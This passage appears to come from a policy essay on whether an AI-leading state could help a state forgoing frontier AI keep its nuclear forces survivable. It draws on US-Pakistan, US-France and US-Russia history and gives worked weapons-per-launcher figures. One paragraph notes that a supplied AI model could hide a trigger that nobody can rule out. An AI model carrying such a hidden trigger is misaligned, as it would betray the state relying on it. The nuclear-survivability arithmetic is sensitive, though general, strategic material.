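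Washington considered supplying Pakistan with permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from detonating without the right code, but decided that the law didn't allow it. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, according to ENN's *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*. Pakistan suspected that American technology in its warheads might include a secret "kill switch", Business Standard (2007) reported. Such a switch could let Washington stop Pakistan's own commanders from using the weapons.

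Pakistan also kept American experts out of its nuclear sites, according to AFP. Officials in Washington disagreed over whether this secrecy had made the aid less effective. It presumably had, because the experts could not inspect the sites for weaknesses. But Pakistan may have considered the arrangement worthwhile, since it received fences and helicopters without showing a foreign power where its warheads were.

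### Shared warnings and a shared shield

In January 1995 a Russian radar crew took a Norwegian-American research rocket for a possible nuclear attack, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed in 1998 to share information on missile launches. Russia suspended talks on the arrangement the following spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

Fear of the Year 2000 computer bug revived the idea. According to the Clinton Library, 18 Russian military staff worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, and both sides thought it went well. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow. The agreement, printed in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2000), was meant to prevent a launch caused by a false warning, and it left open the possibility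 of other countries joining a system of launch notices.

The centre was to cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse, and was due to be finished by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). It never opened. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. Lawyers were still discussing liability seven years after the planned completion date, as the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) shows. The technology was not the obstacle, since the two governments had shared warnings for four weeks when they faced a deadline.

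In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China create a missile-warning system, but gave no details (Dahlgren (2019), in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System*). Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian security researcher, thought the help was probably limited to advice at that stage, though Russia might later supply radar parts. He thought the system would have a good effect if it only warned China's leaders, but a bad one if China used it to prepare preventive strikes or as part of a missile shield. The public evidence doesn't show how much China's present warning system owes to Russia.

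The Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) argues that Russia's cooperation with China did almost no harm to Russia's security, made life harder for the United States and brought in money. A forgoing state might likewise find a third country more willing to help than the leading state. But RBC-Ukraine (2025) reports that the Pentagon still sees mutual distrust between Moscow and Beijing. A third country would probably not have the best AI either.

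Ronald Reagan made the boldest offer at Reykjavik in October 1986, when he told Mikhail Gorbachev he would sign a treaty to share the benefits of missile defence in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Gorbachev had worried at an earlier summit that missile defence might give the United States a first-strike capability, according to another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. He replied that he couldn't take Reagan's offer seriously, since the United States wouldn't even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milk factories. Reagan answered that he would abandon the project himself if he thought others wouldn't get the benefits, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

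Gorbachev's test is a good one for AI, because a leading state that restricts exports of ordinary AI chips will have trouble persuading a rival that it intends to share its best defensive software. Reagan's plan also made sense only if both sides gave up their missiles, since two equal shields would otherwise have favoured whichever side fired first.

### Law, allies and suspicion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire them. It recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea count as non-nuclear-weapon states. Giving Russia or China warning data would raise no obvious problem. Help for Pakistan is harder to classify. Providing a net to cover a road probably wouldn't help a state "acquire" a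 weapon it already has, but advice on hardening warheads probably would. American law is a further obstacle, as the French and Pakistani cases show.

Tertrais thinks France may be the only country besides Britain that could have received so much American help, because it was both an ally and a nuclear power recognised by the treaty. Russia and China are also recognised but aren't American allies, and the other possible recipients aren't recognised.

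Help could also reward states for building nuclear weapons. If North Korea received foreign advice on hiding its launchers, other governments might conclude that a small arsenal brings assistance as well as safety. A leading state could reduce this incentive by helping only states that gave up something valuable in return, such as a frontier AI programme, and by withholding any help that improved their warheads. That would exclude North Korea, whose cheap alternatives to outside help are among the most dangerous.

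Allies would object too. Ford asked Kissinger whether helping France would be acceptable to the British, and the documents suggest that the United States kept Britain informed despite apparently having promised France that it wouldn't. Japan would be much less understanding if the United States helped China quiet its missile submarines, because the same methods also hide attack submarines, which could sink Japanese ships. Sharing warning data and communications equipment would threaten allies less.

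The recipient's suspicion is hardest to overcome when the help is software. Engineers can take a radio apart, but researchers have no reliable way to prove that a trained AI model contains no hidden trigger. A careful recipient would use a supplied model only to suggest flaws, then have its own staff confirm and repair each one. This guards against bad advice but doesn't reveal flaws missing from the model's output. It also takes skilled people, and a state that has closed its AI laboratories may have trouble keeping them.

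### Combining help with a pledge

| | Help | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps a year for nets and decoys; seven years or more for new submarines | Immediate for a promise; longer for inspections |
| Checkability | The recipient can test most equipment, but not whether software or data is complete | Outsiders can count satellites and interceptors, but not software or intrusions |
| Reversibility | The helper can cut off data and spare parts, but can't take back tunnels or knowledge | The leading state can withdraw after notice, or cheat at once |

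The two can reinforce each other. A cap on radar satellites lets a mobile launcher drive farther between sightings, and hardening the launcher means a weapon must land closer to destroy it. Suppose hardening cuts the lethal distance from 4 km to 2 km, and the earlier formula is applied to a launcher moving at 40 km an hour and a missile that takes 15 minutes to arrive.

| Weapons needed per launcher in open country | Ordinary launcher | Hardened launcher |
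|---|---|---|
| Continuous radar coverage | 7 | 25 |
| Cap of 48 radar satellites | 25 | 100 |

Each measure multiplies the number of weapons an attacker needs by about four, and the two together multiply it by 16. If the leading state then broke the cap, destroying each hardened launcher would still take 25 weapons, or 3,300 for China's 132 intercontinental launchers, far above the old New START limit. The gain is much smaller for launchers confined to a single road, where an attacker would need only ten weapons per launcher even with both measures in place.

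A pledge could also protect the forgoing state while the help takes effect. If new submarines take seven years, the leading state could start by promising not to deploy new tracking systems for seven years. That is easier to believe than a permanent promise, because it spans fewer elections and the forgoing state would have its new submarines at the end. But AI would keep improving after the seven years, and submarines designed at the start might be vulnerable by the time they went to sea.

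The leading state would also have to promise not to plan attacks using what it learned while helping, and nobody could check whether it kept that promise. The forgoing state would therefore be wise to begin with help that reveals little about its forces, such as room for more mobile missiles, lists of software flaws and general advice on decoys. It could ask for help with its submarines and command network later, if the leading state had kept to the limits that outsiders can observe.
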